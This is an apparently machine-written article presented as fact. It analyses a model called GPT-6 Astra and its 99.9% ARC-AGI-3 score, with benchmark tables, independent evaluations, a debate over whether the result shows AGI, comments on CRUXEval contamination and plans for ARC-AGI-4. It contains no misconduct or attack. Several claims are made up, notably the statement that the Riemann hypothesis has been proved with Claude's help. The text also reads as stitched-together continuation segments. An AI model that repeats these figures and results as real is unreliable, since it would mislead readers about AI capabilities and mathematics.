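| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
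| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 |

Several of the biggest gains came on tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and adjusts, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. Gains on tests of medical and scientific knowledge were small. This pattern is consistent with ARC-AGI-3 measuring skill at learning by interaction, but DeepSWE is an exception, since fixing software also involves trying things out. OpenAI changed Astra's pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment training all at once, so the comparison cannot show that the ability behind the ARC score caused the other gains.

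Independent test results are more modest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ran its own version of AutomationBench and scored Astra at 69% and Sol at 60%. On the company's test of long office assignments, Astra's rating was about 90 Elo points higher than Sol's, which on the usual scale means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

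A combined index has also risen much more evenly than the best ARC-AGI-3 score did. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it would have risen about seven points while the best ARC-AGI-3 score went from 0.5% to 99.9%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, released four months apart, differ by 4.4 points on the index.

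ARC Prize's account of Astra's games suggests why the ARC score changed so abruptly. Contrary to its expectations, ARC Prize found a nearly on-off pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Squaring the action ratio makes the jump sharper. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows whether a model has passed a certain threshold, but is much less useful for measuring how far the model is from it.

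Methods that solve ARC puzzles can sometimes work on other problems, even when ARC scores do not predict performance on them. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot, their program-search system without neural networks, to time-series data, though they had to rebuild it for this purpose. They report that it rediscovered differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

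### Is a model that saturates ARC-AGI generally intelligent?

OpenAI's announcement calls Astra the world's most intelligent model. It says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and lists the 99.9% score alongside near-perfect scores in mathematics and in exploiting software flaws. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and said "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about how people will look back on the moment, not as a report of a measurement, and gives his own verdict as "proto-AGI".

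OpenAI's own tables do not support reading the ARC score as a summary of Astra's abilities. Astra trails Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index (61.2 to 65.7) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge (57.2% to 65.0%). It completed 41% of OpenAI's internal data science tasks and 50% of its internal design tasks. OpenAI's definition of AGI also requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The ARC score does not show whether Astra meets that requirement, and OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

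On the day of the ARC result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He found the model impressive and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games, as he had urged AI developers to do for nearly a decade. But he did not accept the score as proof of general intelligence, and he considered the model's robustness the key unknown. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He called his view very tentative.

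Later evidence supports part of Marcus's expectation. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness was not robust, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, although with the Provider Adapter it never fell below 96.7%. The small gain on HealthBench Professional, where another model grades free-form answers, also fits his expectation. But Astra more than doubled Sol's score on business workflows, and Artificial Analysis also found it better at long office assignments. Marcus's distinction between checkable and open-ended work describes the pattern fairly well, but Astra's gains now extend to some open-ended work.

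ARC Prize takes a middle position, calling Astra's result a step change but not AGI. It says the ARC-AGI series measures a "residual gap" between current AI and a system that could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format.

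The correlations are broadly consistent with this position, but they show a weakness in the term "residual gap". Astra has closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 but still falls well short of full marks on many tests of practical work, so each version of the test measures only the part of the gap that its format can reveal. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently" as a person also depends on what one counts. It used about half as many actions as the median player, but it cost about $340 a game, roughly 27 times the $12.78 or so that ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, but this comparison is uneven because Astra's price covers far more than electricity.

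### What CRUXEval can still show

*Codoku* makes a narrower argument about CRUXEval. Benchmarks of this kind assume that the solver cannot run the program and has not been trained on the problems. Coding agents can run the program, and each new round of training on public data makes it more likely that the solver has seen the problems. *Codoku* concludes that CRUXEval remains valuable for "bare models", which have no tools, but no longer suits agents.

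This is right about agents, but too generous about the strongest models without tools. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tied at 99.1% on CRUXEval but scored 20 points apart on new inputs, so even without tools the published problems did not reveal the difference between them. The benchmark is still useful for testing small models and for developers studying what a particular kind of training changed. For testing leading models, its method of generating new functions is more useful than its 800 published functions.

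The five agents tested in *Codoku* solved between 39% and 77% of its small puzzles, and the best of them solved 54% of the large ones, so there is room for scores to rise. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within five points of each other overall on the puzzles. They are also close on DeepSWE (73.7% and 72.7%) but far apart on ARC-AGI-3. A replacement that tests reasoning about programs with tools may therefore track software engineering better than ARC-AGI-3 does, though two models are too few to establish this.

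### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a solver to create new ideas, not just apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

Recent mathematical results complicate the plan's assumption that current models lack the ability to invent. OpenAI's announcement reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until a mathematician recently lowered it to 240. According to Faisal, the organisers answer that models can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. They cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge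 produced with Claude, and credit such results to the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results count against that last claim. Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture and scored 83% on research-level mathematics, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Either research mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 require different abilities, or the Standard harness prevented Sol from using abilities it already had. OpenAI's rerun with retained reasoning suggests that the harness explains part of the gap, but Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games.

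The organisers' distinction between solving a stated problem and finding one worth stating is sensible, but it will be hard to turn into a test. If a program can check the answers, developers can generate similar tasks in bulk and reward models for solving them, as they could with earlier versions. If people have to judge which ideas are new, the scores will depend on who the judges are, and ARC-AGI will lose the exact marking that has made its results easy to trust.
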